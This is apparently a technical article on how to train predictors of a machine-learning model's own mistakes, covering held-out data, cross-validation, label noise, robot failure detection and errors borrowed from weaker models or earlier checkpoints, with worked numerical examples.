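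This predictor already worked well with 160 graded answers, and 2,560 were enough to match the results from all 48,540. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues had chosen datasets on which the models' accuracy was in the middle range, so 160 answers would have included dozens of errors. The MNIST validation set with which ConfidNet did so badly had about as many. The tasks are very different, but ConfidNet probably did worse partly because it has several layers to train, while the simple predictor only has to estimate two averages. A simple predictor therefore seems the safer choice when there are few errors.

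The predictor trained on trivia stayed close to chance on GSM8K's math problems however many trivia answers it learned from, with AUROCs between 0.499 and 0.601 across six models. The models got more than half of the GSM8K problems wrong, so the low scores were not due to a shortage of errors in the test. Predictors trained and tested on the same dataset generally did decently, which again suggests that the problem was where the training outcomes came from.

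Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared predictors trained on the base model's features with predictors trained on a numerical representation of the question's text, produced by an unrelated model. With Llama 3.1 8B as the base model, the text-based predictor did better on new trivia questions (AUROC 0.852 against 0.804) but worse on questions about the birth years of notable people (0.630 against 0.722). The researchers suspect that the text-based predictor relied on cues specific to the trivia questions. Testing on held-out trivia questions can't reveal such a shortcut, because it works on them too.

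A predictor may still rank answers well on a new dataset while its scores become unreliable. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) used 70% of their graded answers (about 10,000) for training, 5% for adjusting the scores and 25% for testing. They trained one predictor on answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and tested it on TriviaQA. Its AUROC was 0.896, compared with 0.895 for a predictor trained on TriviaQA, but its predicted probabilities were off by an average of 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the TriviaQA predictor. Adjusting the scores with 5% of the TriviaQA answers, or about 700, reduced this error to 0.031. If the ranking still holds on a new set of questions, a few hundred fresh outcomes may therefore be enough to correct the scores.

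A predictor can also rank answers well by recognizing hard questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models (2026)* therefore adds a second test, which compares right and wrong answers to the same question. Sampling several answers per question makes this possible. Recognizing hard questions is enough for deciding which ones should go to a person, but it doesn't help pick the best of several answers to one question. A predictor that sees only the question cannot make that choice.

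As the base model improves, it makes fewer errors, and those errors may also become harder to predict. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained predictors for GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model with adjustable reasoning effort. They took the majority vote of five attempts as the model's answer to each mathematics problem. From the lowest to the highest reasoning effort, the model's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the AUROC of a linear predictor fell from 0.78 to 0.64.

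The shortage of errors may be only part of the reason. This predictor uses the model's features from before it starts to answer, and at the higher settings the model does more of the work after that point. A small neural network used instead of the linear predictor scored 0.79, 0.67 and 0.76 at the three settings, so some of the errors were still predictable at the highest one. The results are uneven, so any single figure is weak evidence.

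### Trial runs for robots

Many robots learn by imitating recorded demonstrations of people doing the task. These demonstrations are normally all successful, so the training set has no failures even before the robot memorizes anything, and holding out some of the demonstrations wouldn't provide any. Developers can let the robot try the task and record when it fails, or try to train the failure predictor without examples of failure.

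*SAFE (2025)* takes the first route, for large models that control a robot from camera images and written instructions. It runs the robot on several tasks, labels each run as a success or a failure, and trains a small network on the control model's internal features. Each label applies to the whole run, so nobody has to mark the moment when it went wrong. It keeps some tasks out of training to test whether the predictor works on unseen tasks. For the other tasks, it trains on some runs and uses the rest to choose settings, so the results on those tasks are probably a little optimistic.

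The predictors had few failures to learn from. One simulated benchmark had ten tasks with 50 runs each, and training used 60% of the runs on seven tasks, or 210 runs. The control model π0 succeeded on 85.2% of all runs, so its predictor would have had only about 31 failures to train on. OpenVLA succeeded on 53.7%, which would give about 97 failures. The predictors still had almost the same AUROC on unseen tasks, 73.3% for π0 and 73.5% for OpenVLA. A score based on OpenVLA's output probabilities reached only 53.8%.

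On a real robot arm, the experimenters collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs for each of 13 tasks. The predictor's AUROC was 86.8% on new runs of tasks from training but only 64.2% on unseen tasks, which was still the best result among the methods tested. The real tasks were more varied than the simulated ones, and the paper suggests their failures had less in common.

Collecting a fixed number of failures takes more runs when the robot is more reliable. It takes about 60 runs to get 30 failures at a 50% success rate, and about 1,500 at 98%. *SAFE* left out one simulated task because the robot succeeded on 98% of attempts. Using equal numbers of successes and failures also makes failures far more common in the data than they are for a reliable robot, which distorts any threshold or probability based on those runs.

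Trial runs can also contain shortcuts. In one of the simulators, a run ended as soon as the robot succeeded, while a failed run continued until time was up, so a predictor could have separated the two perfectly by counting seconds. For the evaluation, all runs of a task were therefore cut to the length of the shortest one. With one control model, the predictor identified 40% of the failures after the first time step, when little could have gone wrong yet. It may have recognized difficult tasks or starting positions rather than mistakes, which is still useful for early warning.

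**Learning from successes alone.** Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, take the second route with a method called FAIL-Detect. They argue that robots fail in too many ways for anyone to collect examples of them all, and cite an earlier project that needed about 2,000 trial runs. Their method treats anything sufficiently unlike a success as a likely failure:

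1. Train a model on the observations from successful demonstrations, so that it gives low scores to familiar situations and high scores to unusual ones.
2. Let the robot attempt the task, keep the successful runs, and record how their scores develop over time.
3. Set a threshold for each moment of the run, so that at most a chosen share of successful runs will ever cross it.
4. In use, raise an alarm when the score crosses the threshold.

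The best-performing score in step 1 comes from a network that learns to convert familiar observations into random noise of a typical size, so an unusually large result indicates an unfamiliar situation. The limit on false alarms in step 3 holds only if later successful runs resemble those used to set the threshold.

Xu and colleagues report an average balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. These averages use the best of several candidate scores in each setting, so any single score chosen beforehand would probably do somewhat worse. Still, both averages are well above the 50% expected from guessing, and the method needed no failures for training.

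This approach can raise false alarms because an unusual situation does not always lead to failure. When Xu and colleagues changed the starting conditions for real robots, such as by giving one a green towel after training it on white and grey ones, most of the scores triggered alarms on many successful runs, and in some cases on nearly all of them. Setting the thresholds with successful runs under the new conditions worked better, but this requires collecting fresh outcomes again. The approach can also miss failures that occur in situations that look familiar.

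*SAFE* compares its predictor with two of FAIL-Detect's scores, adapted to learn from failures as well as successes. On the real robot arm, the adapted scores reached AUROCs of at most 64.4% on the training tasks and 52.2% on unseen ones, well below *SAFE*'s predictor. Because the scores were adapted, the comparison doesn't settle whether collecting failures is worthwhile, but it suggests that failures are most useful to a predictor trained directly to tell them from successes.

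### Which mistakes these errors cover

Held-out data and fresh outcomes contain the deployed model's own natural errors in roughly the proportions in which they occur, except where label noise is counted as error. The predictor's training data will therefore include most of the common kinds of mistake and few of the rare ones. A kind that accounts for 1% of errors would appear about 17 times in the CIFAR-100 validation set, but quite possibly not at all in the MNIST one.

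Errors under rare conditions are even harder to collect, because the condition has to occur before the model can fail under it. Suppose one image in 1,000 is blurred and the base model is wrong on half of the blurred images. A held-out set of 5,000 images would contain about five blurred ones, and the model would be wrong on two or three of them, which is too few to train or test a failure predictor. The held-out set would also contain no examples of conditions that first appear after it was collected.

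The published results may also make this approach look better than it would be for very reliable models. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues chose datasets with plenty of wrong answers, *SAFE* dropped a task that the robot almost always completed, and Xu and colleagues dropped one that the robot never failed. These choices were sensible for the experiments, but they leave little evidence about base models that rarely fail. For those models, even a large set of fresh outcomes may contain only a few errors, nearly all from conditions that were common during collection.

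## Using cross-validation to find errors across the whole training set

Holding out data forces a choice between a better base model and more errors for the failure predictor. Cross-validation avoids much of this trade-off, because every labelled example takes a turn as held-out data. Its usual purpose is to estimate a model's error rate, but here the individual mistakes matter more than the rate. The procedure is:

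1. Set aside a test set. Divide the remaining labelled data into K equal parts, often five or ten, keeping related examples together.
2. For each part, train a new model on the other K − 1 parts, using the base model's architecture and settings.
3. Run this model on its missing part. For each example, record whether the answer was wrong, along with the evidence that the failure predictor will use.
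4. Pool the records from all K parts, which gives one record for every example.
5. Fit the failure predictor to the pooled records.
6. Train the base model on all K parts and deploy it with the failure predictor.

The models in step 2 are fold models, and their mistakes in step 3 are out-of-fold errors. Corbière and colleagues found about 1,700 errors on CIFAR-100 with a 10% validation split. At the same error rate, cross-validation would find about 17,000 errors among all 50,000 images, and the base model would still train on every image.

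Because step 2 holds each example out of training, these errors include Meek's boundary errors, which are missing from training-set errors. Cross-validation also makes rare conditions easier to cover. In the earlier example, cross-validation on 50,000 images would find about 25 errors on the rare blurred images instead of two or three. It still can't cover conditions that never occur in the data.

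The test set in step 1 is still needed because the final base model has trained on everything else. Testing the failure predictor on the pooled records would only measure how well it predicts the fold models' mistakes.

### Where the procedure comes from

*Stacked Generalization* (Wolpert, 1992) describes the general form. The method leaves out each example in turn, trains one or more models on the rest, and records their predictions for the omitted example. A second-level model takes these predictions as inputs and learns to give the correct output. The method then retrains the first-level models on all the data. Wolpert mainly wanted to combine several models, but he also described a version with only one, in which the second-level model estimates the first model's error, as a failure predictor does, and then corrects it.

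Wolpert called choosing the second-level model's inputs a "black art". For classification, *Issues in Stacked Generalization* reports the best results when that model receives the first-level models' confidence as well as their predictions.

Platt scaling, which John Platt introduced in 1999, uses the same idea to turn the raw scores of a support vector machine into probabilities. It fits an S-shaped curve to pairs of scores and labels. Scores on the training examples are poorly suited to this because training pushes many of them to exactly 1 or −1, which rarely happens with new examples. The scores can instead come from a held-out portion of the data, such as 30%, or from three-fold cross-validation.

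Another early case comes from parsers, which work out the grammatical structure of sentences. In *Coarse-to-fine n-best parsing and MaxEnt discriminative reranking*, Charniak and Johnson (2005) had a parser propose up to 50 structures for each sentence and trained a second model to pick the best one. They followed a cross-validation scheme from earlier work by Michael Collins, so the parser never parsed a sentence it had trained on. If it had, its first choice would presumably have been right unusually often, and the second model would have learned to rely on it too much. Picking among the candidates raised the f-score, a measure of how many phrases the parser gets right, from 89.7% to 91.0%, while a perfect choice would have reached 96.8%. The gain comes from the whole method, so it doesn't show how much the cross-validation contributed.

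### DEUP and SCROSS

*DEUP* (Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, 2021) trains a second model to predict the base model's loss on new examples. It does this to estimate epistemic uncertainty, the part of the expected loss that more data or a better model could remove. If the unavoidable noise in the labels can be estimated, *DEUP* subtracts it from the predicted loss. It gets the losses for training the second model from a held-out set if one is available, and otherwise from a version of cross-validation.

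For CIFAR-10, each of five fold models trained on eight of the ten classes, and the other two supplied the out-of-fold losses. The base model then trained on all ten. No fold model could correctly classify images from the two classes it hadn't seen, so these losses differ from those on ordinary mistakes. The second model mostly learns from them how a network behaves on unfamiliar kinds of objects.

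The main test used the house numbers in SVHN, which belong to none of CIFAR-10's ten classes. The base model gives each class a separate yes-or-no probability, so the right response to a house number is a low probability for all ten. The rank correlation between predicted and actual loss was 0.426 for the failure predictor and 0.381 for a deep ensemble, which measures uncertainty by the disagreement among several networks trained from different random starts. With a larger base model, the figures were 0.465 and 0.401. Both methods had an AUROC of 0.933 at telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 images, but detecting unfamiliar inputs is easier to define and less useful here than predicting mistakes.

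Pugnana and Ruggieri, in *A Model-Agnostic Heuristics for Selective Classification* (2023), use out-of-fold records more simply. Their method, SCROSS, is for two-class problems in which the system should answer a chosen share of cases, such as 75%, and decline the rest. It pools the fold models' maximum class probabilities and uses them to set the threshold for answering. It trains no failure predictor, and setting the threshold doesn't require knowing which answers were wrong.

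Pugnana and Ruggieri compare SCROSS with PLUGIN, which sets its threshold on a single validation set. They tested four methods on eight datasets at six target shares, making 48 comparisons. SCROSS came closest to the target share in 19 comparisons and PLUGIN in 11. SCROSS had the best accuracy on the answered cases in 27 comparisons and PLUGIN in 16 (ties count for both). On the seven tabular datasets, mostly credit records, the accuracy of the two usually differed by well under one percentage point.

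The only large difference was on photographs of cats and dogs. With a target of 75%, SCROSS was right on 99.4% of the cases it answered and PLUGIN on 95.9%. The gap probably comes from the networks and has little to do with the thresholds. PLUGIN was right on 96.4% of cases when it answered nearly all of them, so declining its least confident cases made it slightly less accurate. Its confidence scores must have been nearly useless, and no threshold could fix that. The two methods used the same architecture but trained separate networks, and PLUGIN's had less data. The reported margins of error come from resampling the test set, so they don't include variation between training runs.

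So neither DEUP nor SCROSS tests the plain procedure, which uses random folds to train a failure predictor on ordinary misclassifications. The case for this procedure depends largely on how similar the fold models' errors are to the base model's.

### How many errors the models share

The main flaw of the procedure is that out-of-fold errors belong to other models. We can work out how serious this is from a few error rates. On new examples, let

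- *a* be the base model's error rate,
- *b* be a fold model's error rate,
- *d* be the share of examples on which the two give different answers,
- *s* be the share on which both are wrong, and
- *t* be the share on which both are wrong with different answers.

The models disagree when only the base model is wrong, when only the fold model is wrong, or when both are wrong in different ways. These cases have shares a − s, b − s and t, so

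d = (a − s) + (b − s) + t

and therefore

s = (a + b − d + t) / 2

If *a* = *b* = *d* = 5%, then *s* is 2.5% plus half of *t*, so the models share at least half of their errors. With two classes, two wrong answers on the same example must match, so *t* is zero and the share is exactly half. With more classes, the share can be anywhere from half to 100%.

A fold model's mistakes are then strong evidence about the base model, which would also get at least 50% of those examples wrong if it had not trained on them, compared with 5% of all examples. The fold model's other errors depend on the run's random initial weights, data order and left-out examples. A failure predictor trained on pooled results from several runs learns how often models of this type fail on an input, but it can't learn the peculiarities of the model in use.

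Repeating the procedure with new random splits gives each example several out-of-fold outcomes. The share that are wrong can serve as a graded target, which separates examples that are reliably hard from those that one model happened to miss. The share that are correct estimates the chance of a correct answer when the example is not in the training set, which is one part of Feldman and Zhang's memorization score. In experiments with very little data, Lahlou and colleagues similarly split the data in half, trained on each half in turn, and then repeated this with a new split.

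If two models each have a 5% error rate, a reasonable guess is that they disagree on 5% of examples, though it could be anything from 0% to 10%. *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) found that disagreement was close to the test error for several kinds of network on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. When two networks had the same training data but different random starts or data orders, the test error was typically 1 to 1.3 times the disagreement. When they trained on separate halves of the data, it was 0.9 to 1 times the disagreement.

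With these ratios, the formula gives a minimum share of common errors of 50% to 62% for networks trained on the same data, and 44% to 50% for networks trained on separate data. With five folds, each fold model trains on 80% of the base model's data, so the minimum is probably around half.

Jiang and colleagues prove that the error and the disagreement are equal on average if the collection of possible training runs is calibrated. This means that when a share *q* of the runs choose a class, that class is correct a share *q* of the time, counting all classes together. Suppose 80% of runs call certain pictures cats and 20% call them dogs, and that 80% of these pictures are cats and the rest are dogs. A random run is wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Two random runs disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, which is also 0.32.

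Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that this definition of calibration is so strong that the result follows almost immediately. They also call the approach circular, because it is meant to estimate the error rate without labels, but checking the calibration on a new dataset requires them. In their experiments, deep ensembles were less calibrated where their members disagreed more, even on data from the same source as the training data.

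The objection matters less here because the formula for *s* is simple arithmetic and doesn't depend on calibration. The test set has labels, so developers can run a fold model on it and count the shared errors directly. But the objection is a good reason not to assume that half the errors are shared under new conditions. If a change in the inputs raises both error rates to 20%, the models share at least 75% of their errors when disagreement is 10%, but the minimum falls to 25% when disagreement is 30%.

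### Fold models train on less data

Each fold model trains on only part of the base model's data, so it usually makes more mistakes. The table uses the same assumptions as the earlier example on held-out data: 50,000 examples, a 5% error rate for the base model, and error rates proportional to 1/√n. The last column includes training the final base model and assumes that training time is proportional to the amount of data.

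| Folds | Data per fold model | Fold models' error rate | Out-of-fold errors | Cost, in full training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 7.1% | 3,536 | 2 |
| 5 | 80% | 5.6% | 2,795 | 5 |
| 10 | 90% | 5.3% | 2,635 | 10 |
| 20 | 95% | 5.1% | 2,565 | 20 |

With five folds, the extra data would have prevented about 300 of the errors. These errors probably do little harm to the ranking, since an example that needs the extra data is likely to be fairly hard anyway. But they make the predicted failure probabilities too high, by about an eighth in this example. Thresholds can also be inaccurate. When Pugnana and Ruggieri used two folds for the cats and dogs and aimed to answer 75% of cases, the final network answered 90.9%. It had trained on twice as many images as the fold models and was probably more confident. Five folds came much closer, at 79.4%. Ten folds gave 65.8%. The fold models'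 smaller training sets can't explain a result below the target, so chance differences between training runs must matter too. The safest way to set a threshold is to use a modest set of fresh labelled examples.

Agić and Schluter (2017), in *How (not) to train a dependency parser*, studied a related mismatch. A dependency parser links each word of a sentence to the word it depends on, using tags such as "noun" and "verb" as clues. People usually supply the tags in its training data, but when the parser is in use, the tags come from an automatic tagger that makes mistakes. Many researchers therefore tag the training sentences by cross-validation, known in the field as jackknifing, so that the parser trains on imperfect tags too. In a survey of 70 papers that did this, about 80% used ten folds, apparently out of habit.

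Agić and Schluter tested the practice on 26 languages. With good taggers in use, the best version of jackknifing raised the share of correctly linked words from 79.7% to 80.8%. Ten folds did only 0.2 points worse than the best setting on average. With poor taggers in use, which got only 72% of tags right, the choice mattered far more:

| Source of the tags in the parser's training data | Correctly linked words, with poor taggers in use |
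|---|---|
| People | 60.6% |
| Cross-validation, best number of folds | 64.7% |
| Taggers trained on a small share of the data, usually 5% | 68.6% |
| The same poor taggers | 75.4% |

Ordinary cross-validation could not produce tags as bad as those the parser would encounter. Taggers trained on very little data came closer, but the best results came from tagging the parser's training sentences with the taggers actually in use. These taggers had learned from other text, so they made realistic mistakes on those sentences. In a further experiment, parsers were trained on one language and applied to another, and automatically tagging their training data gave no clear benefit.

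Agić and Schluter conclude that jackknifing is justified within a single language if researchers choose its settings carefully. Their results apply only loosely to failure prediction, because a failure predictor has to find errors, while a parser only has to tolerate wrong tags. Still, the results suggest that out-of-fold errors are a decent substitute for the base model's own errors on new data when the fold models perform about as well as the base model will in use, and that the base model's own errors are better if there are enough of them.

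### Internal features from separate runs do not match

A failure predictor that uses the base model's internal features faces a more basic problem, because the same unit can represent different things in different fold models. Unit 17 of the last hidden layer may respond to fur in one fold model and to wheels in another. We can reorder the units in that layer, and rearrange the weights on either side to match, without changing any of the network's answers, so training doesn't determine which unit responds to which feature.

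Pooling these features gives the predictor examples in K different coordinate systems, and it then has to work in the final base model's, which is different again. For example, with the simple predictor that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used, the lines connecting the two averages would point in different directions for unrelated networks and partly cancel out.

The mismatch may be much smaller if all the models start from the same pretrained network and change little during fine-tuning. Developers can check this by training the predictor on features from all but one of the fold models and testing it on features from the remaining one. If the predictor fails there, it will probably fail on the base model too.

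There are several ways around the problem.

**The predictor can use the input alone**, since an image has the same pixels whichever network classifies it. But the predictor then has to learn from scratch what makes an image hard, and it has no information about the base model's answer. In Lahlou and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, a predictor given only the image reached a rank correlation of 0.352 with the actual loss, below the deep ensemble's 0.381.

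**The predictor can take the output probabilities as input.** The probability of "cat" means roughly the same thing in every run. A predictor that receives only the maximum class probability can't improve on the baseline's AUROC unless it reverses part of the baseline's ranking, so it should also receive the other probabilities. Even then, it lacks any information that the final layer discards. The probabilities also differ slightly between the fold models and the base model, because fold models tend to be less confident.

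**The failure predictor's inputs should mean the same thing for every model.** Lahlou and colleagues calculate two numbers for each image: how typical it is of the model's training data, and how uncertain a separate probabilistic model is about it. They refit both calculations for each fold model and for the final base model, which keeps the numbers comparable. These two inputs gave a correlation of 0.419, and adding the image itself lowered it to 0.382. Adding instead a marker for whether the image was in the training data raised it to 0.426. The marker lets the failure predictor also train on ordinary training-set losses without treating them as losses on new images.

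One option is to **deploy the fold models** as an ensemble instead of retraining a final model. Each fold model has its own failure predictor, trained on that model's features and out-of-fold errors. This avoids applying a predictor to a model whose features and errors differ from those it was trained on. But with five folds, each predictor has only a fifth of the errors to train on, and every new input requires running all five models.

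The training set can't be used to estimate how often the ensemble's joint answer is wrong on new examples, because four of the five fold models have trained on each training example. One option is to average the failure scores of the models that gave the winning answer and check the result on the test set. Disagreement among the models can also serve as a failure score and needs no extra training, so a trained predictor should have to beat both disagreement and the maximum class probability.

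### Wrong labels become false errors

Cross-validation can count correct predictions as errors when training labels are wrong. A model that has memorized the training set reproduces the wrong labels, so these examples don't count as errors. But a fold model that has not trained on a mislabelled picture of a cat may well classify it as a cat, and the procedure then records a correct answer as a mistake. Held-out data has the same problem in the same proportion.

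Suppose 500 of 50,000 labels are wrong, and the fold models' wrong answers never happen to match a wrong label. The pool then contains:

| True error rate of the fold models | Genuine errors | False errors | False share of all positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,500 | 475 | 16% |
| 1% | 500 | 495 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 500 | 91% |

For a very accurate base model, the failure predictor would mostly learn to find labelling mistakes.

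The damage depends on where the wrong labels are. If a share *m* of labels is wrong regardless of the input, an input with a true risk *e* appears to have a risk of about m + (1 − m)e. This raises all the risks but keeps their order, so with enough data the predictor would still rank inputs correctly. But real labelling mistakes tend to cluster. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) estimates that 645 pictures of missiles in ImageNet carry the label "projectile", a broader class that includes missiles. ImageNet also has two classes for the same kind of swimsuit. A failure predictor trained on such data could learn that the base model fails on missiles when it is naming them correctly.

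Northcutt and colleagues' method uses cross-validation to look for wrong labels:

1. Collect out-of-fold probabilities for every example.
2. For each class, average the probability of that class over all examples with that label. This average is the threshold for the class.
3. If an example's probability for some other class reaches that class's threshold, count the example as probably mislabelled. If several classes qualify, take the one with the highest probability.
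4. Remove the suspect examples and train on the rest, with adjusted class weights.

Suppose the threshold is 0.9 for cats and 0.7 for dogs. A picture labelled "cat" with a dog probability of 0.75 counts as mislabelled. If a picture is labelled "dog" and has a cat probability of 0.75, the fold model's prediction also differs from the label, but the probability is below the cat threshold, so the picture stays in the pool as an error. The separate thresholds allow for a model that is generally more confident about one class than another.

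When the model's confident answer contradicts the label, the label may be wrong or the model may have made a confident mistake. This is a problem for failure prediction because confident mistakes are the examples a failure predictor most needs to learn from. Northcutt and colleagues acknowledge that separating model error from label noise is hard. They prove that their method finds the wrong labels exactly under certain conditions, including that the chance of a labelling mistake depends only on the true class. That assumption fails if, for example, blurred pictures are harder for people to label.

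*Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) compares the errors the method suspects in CIFAR-10 with the labels that several people gave to the same images, and finds that they do not match the errors those people recognize. It is therefore better to use the method to decide which examples a person should check first than to trust it blindly. If the recorded label is wrong and the fold model was right, the example can stay in the pool as a correct case. Deleting it would remove evidence that the model handles such inputs well.

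### Cost and cheaper substitutes

Five-fold cross-validation takes about five times as much computing as training the base model once. SCROSS took 5.8 times as long as PLUGIN on the cats and dogs data, although the fold models can train in parallel on different machines. One complete run of DEUP on CIFAR-10 took 1.5 to 2 days on a single V100, an older data-centre chip. That is practical for small networks, but repeating the initial training of a large language model five times is impractical. Cross-validating only the fine-tuning stage takes much less computing, but it can't undo any memorization from the earlier training.

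Another option is to train only one or two of the fold models. In the example with 50,000 images, a single fold model trained on 80% of the data would make about 560 errors on the other 20%, and the base model could still train on all the data. Training both would take as much compute as 1.8 full training runs. The predictor would then depend on random variation in a single fold model's training run, so this works best when errors are common enough that 20% of the data contains plenty of them.

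**Out-of-bag predictions** come from bagging, which builds an ensemble by training each model on *n* examples drawn at random, with repeats, from a set of *n*. Each draw misses a given example with probability 1 − 1/n, so all *n* draws miss it with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 37%. In an ensemble of 25 models, about nine will not have trained on any given example. Their majority vote is the out-of-bag prediction for that example, and it shows how a smaller version of the ensemble does on new data, which the five fold models could not show. For a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees that usually trains this way, finding the out-of-bag errors takes almost no extra computation.

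Bagging is less attractive for neural networks, since each network trains on only about 63% of the distinct examples. Jiang and colleagues note that ensembles are usually more accurate and better calibrated when every member trains on the full data. But any set of networks trained on random subsets provides the same kind of evidence as bagging, because each network can be tested on the examples it left out. Feldman and Zhang's networks each left out 30% of the data, so every image has predictions from hundreds or more networks that didn't train on it.

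**Approximate leave-one-out** tries to calculate what the base model would have answered without a given example, with no retraining. In ordinary linear regression the calculation is exact:

error without the example = error with the example / (1 − h)

Here *h* is the example's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly its own label pulls the prediction. With a leverage of 0.8, an error of 0.1 becomes 0.5. For other models with a smooth loss, a single correction based on the slope and curvature of the loss gives an approximation.

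This method starts from the finished model, so its estimated errors have the advantage of being close to the base model's own. It is harder to apply to large networks, because their training rarely ends at a clean minimum and the full curvature calculation is enormous. Applying it only to the final layer takes much less computation, but Feldman and Zhang found that most memorization happens in earlier layers, so this shortcut would probably miss most of the errors that leaving an example out would reveal. The features would also still come from a network that had trained on that example.

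## Borrowing errors from weaker models and earlier checkpoints

Cross-validation finds errors at roughly the rate at which the base model makes them in use. If the base model hardly ever fails, that still leaves too few. A weaker relative of the base model fails more often, and if it fails in similar places, its errors can stand in for the missing ones. The relative may be a checkpoint (a snapshot saved earlier in training), a smaller model of the same family, or a copy with a deliberate handicap. The procedure is:

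1. Run one or more weaker relatives on labelled examples, or let them attempt the task, and record each success and failure.
2. Fit the failure predictor to these records. If they come from several models, include an input that indicates each model's strength, such as how far its training had progressed.
3. Apply the predictor to the base model, with this input set to the base model's own value.
4. Test the predictor on fresh outcomes from the base model itself.

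Early checkpoints can supply errors with almost no extra work. During the first pass over the training data, developers can record whether the network answers each example correctly just before training on it, when the network can't yet have memorized the answer.

### Finding the rare failures of a trained agent

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) applied this idea to two kinds of agents that learn by trial and error in simulation. One drives a car and fails if it hits a wall, and the other controls a humanoid body and fails if it falls over. After fewer than 300,000 training episodes (single attempts at the task), the median humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes.

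Uesato and colleagues therefore trained the failure predictor on records from the agent's own training, when it was less reliable. Each record contains the starting condition (the shape of the track or the initial pose), the stage of training and the outcome. The humanoid records also contain the amount of random noise in the agent's actions. They left out the beginning of training, when the agents failed very often, and kept the last 150,000 driving episodes and the last 200,000 humanoid episodes.

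To find a failure of the finished agent, they drew 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses and ran the agent on the one with the highest failure score. They repeated this with new draws until the agent failed. The table gives the median number of episodes this took across five agents of each kind.

| | Random testing | Rerunning failures from training | Failure predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | no failures found | 5 |
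| Humanoid | 110,000 | 10,000 | 33 |

The median saving over random testing was 198-fold for driving and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. With predictor training time included, the search was still 27 times faster for driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid.

The finished humanoid agents handled nearly all of the poses that had once made them fall, and one handled all of them, so the old failures were of limited use as test cases. They were much more useful for training the predictor, which could learn from them what makes a pose difficult and apply this to new poses.

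Finding one failure is a fairly easy test, since a predictor can pass it by recognizing a single kind of failure. In a second experiment, Uesato and colleagues used the predictor to estimate the agent's overall failure rate. They tested a random starting condition *x* with probability √f(x), where f(x) is its failure score, and weighted each failure by 1/√f(x) to correct for this selection. If the predictor gave very low scores to a common kind of failure, the few that turned up would have very large weights, and the estimates would vary widely.

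This method needed 750 driving episodes to produce an estimate within a factor of three of the true value with 95% confidence, while random testing needed 11,000. For the humanoid, it needed 15,000 episodes, while random testing needed 510,000. The predictor must therefore have covered most of the finished agents' failures reasonably well.

Some design details make the results harder to interpret. The driving agents trained on tracks with sharper turns than the test tracks, so the extra failures came from harder conditions as well as weaker agents. The humanoid agents' reliability rose and fell during training, and the search for failures used each agent's best checkpoint instead of its last, so some of the "earlier" failures may have come from checkpoints after the best one. The experiments also lack a comparison with a predictor trained on the finished agent's own failures, which would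 have taken far too many episodes to collect, so we don't know how much accuracy was lost by borrowing failures.

### Holding a model back on purpose

The predictors in these experiments saw only the starting condition. Other failure predictors read the base model's answer as well. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained "verifiers" that read a solution to a school math problem and score how likely its final answer is to be right. They proceeded as follows:

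1. Fine-tune a language model for two passes over 7,500 training problems.
2. Sample 100 solutions to each of the same problems, and label each solution by its final answer. This gives 750,000 examples.
3. Train the verifier on them for one pass.
4. In use, sample 100 solutions to a new problem and return the one with the highest score.

Cobbe and colleagues stopped after two passes because longer training made the model overconfident and its solutions too similar. With more passes, the accuracy of a single answer to a new problem kept improving, but the share of problems solved at least once in 100 attempts peaked within the first few passes and then fell. Longer training would presumably also have made wrong solutions to the training problems scarcer, as the model memorized those problems, but they don't report this.

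With a verifier, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that had only ordinary fine-tuning. The test solutions came from the same briefly trained model as the solutions in the verifier's training data, so the experiment doesn't show whether a verifier can judge a stronger model. It does suggest that deploying the weaker model itself could avoid the need for that, if choosing among many answers more than makes up for the lower quality of each one.

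In *Real-time Prediction of Segmentation Quality*, Robinson, Oktay and colleagues (2018) trained a predictor that takes a heart scan and an automatic outline of the heart's parts. It predicts the outline's Dice score, which measures overlap with a manual outline on a scale from 0 to 1. To produce outlines of every quality, including bad ones, they trained a random forest of 350 decision trees and ran it at ten depths between 2 and 40. A shallow tree applies only a few tests to each point in the scan, so it tends to produce crude outlines.

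The forest produced 29,292 outlines of 4,882 scans, exactly six per scan. The paper does not explain why it isn't ten. Robinson and colleagues then drew 1,610 outlines from each tenth of the Dice scale, so the final set of 16,100 contained as many terrible outlines as excellent ones.

On test outlines from this balanced set, the predicted score was off by 0.03 on average, and the predictor was 97% accurate at telling whether the score was above or below 0.7. Always answering "below" would have been right about 70% of the time. Because the test outlines came from the same forest, the result doesn't show whether the predictor would catch the failures of another method, such as a neural network. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor may have learned features specific to random forests, and suggest training on outlines from several methods.

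### What has to carry over

Borrowed errors are useful if the order of difficulty stays the same from the weaker model to the base model, even if the failure rate doesn't. Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with a simple case in which

P(failure) = g(starting condition) × h(agent)

If a weaker agent fails 100 times as often, each episode gives the predictor 100 times as many failures to learn *g* from. The predictor may estimate *h* badly for the finished agent, because that agent rarely fails, but the error is the same for every starting condition and so doesn't affect their ranking. The ranking also carries over whenever the base model's failure probability rises with the weaker model's. As with fold models, the predicted probabilities will usually be too high and need correcting with fresh outcomes.

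Suppose a weak model answers ten questions, A to J, and gets A, B, C and D wrong. The predictor has learned these errors perfectly, so it gives those four questions a score of 1 and the others a score of 0. The table shows how well these scores predict the errors of two final models, with ties counted as half in the AUROC.

| Final model is wrong on | Errors caught | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
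| A and B | both | C, D | 0.875 |
| A and J | only A | B, C, D | 0.56 |

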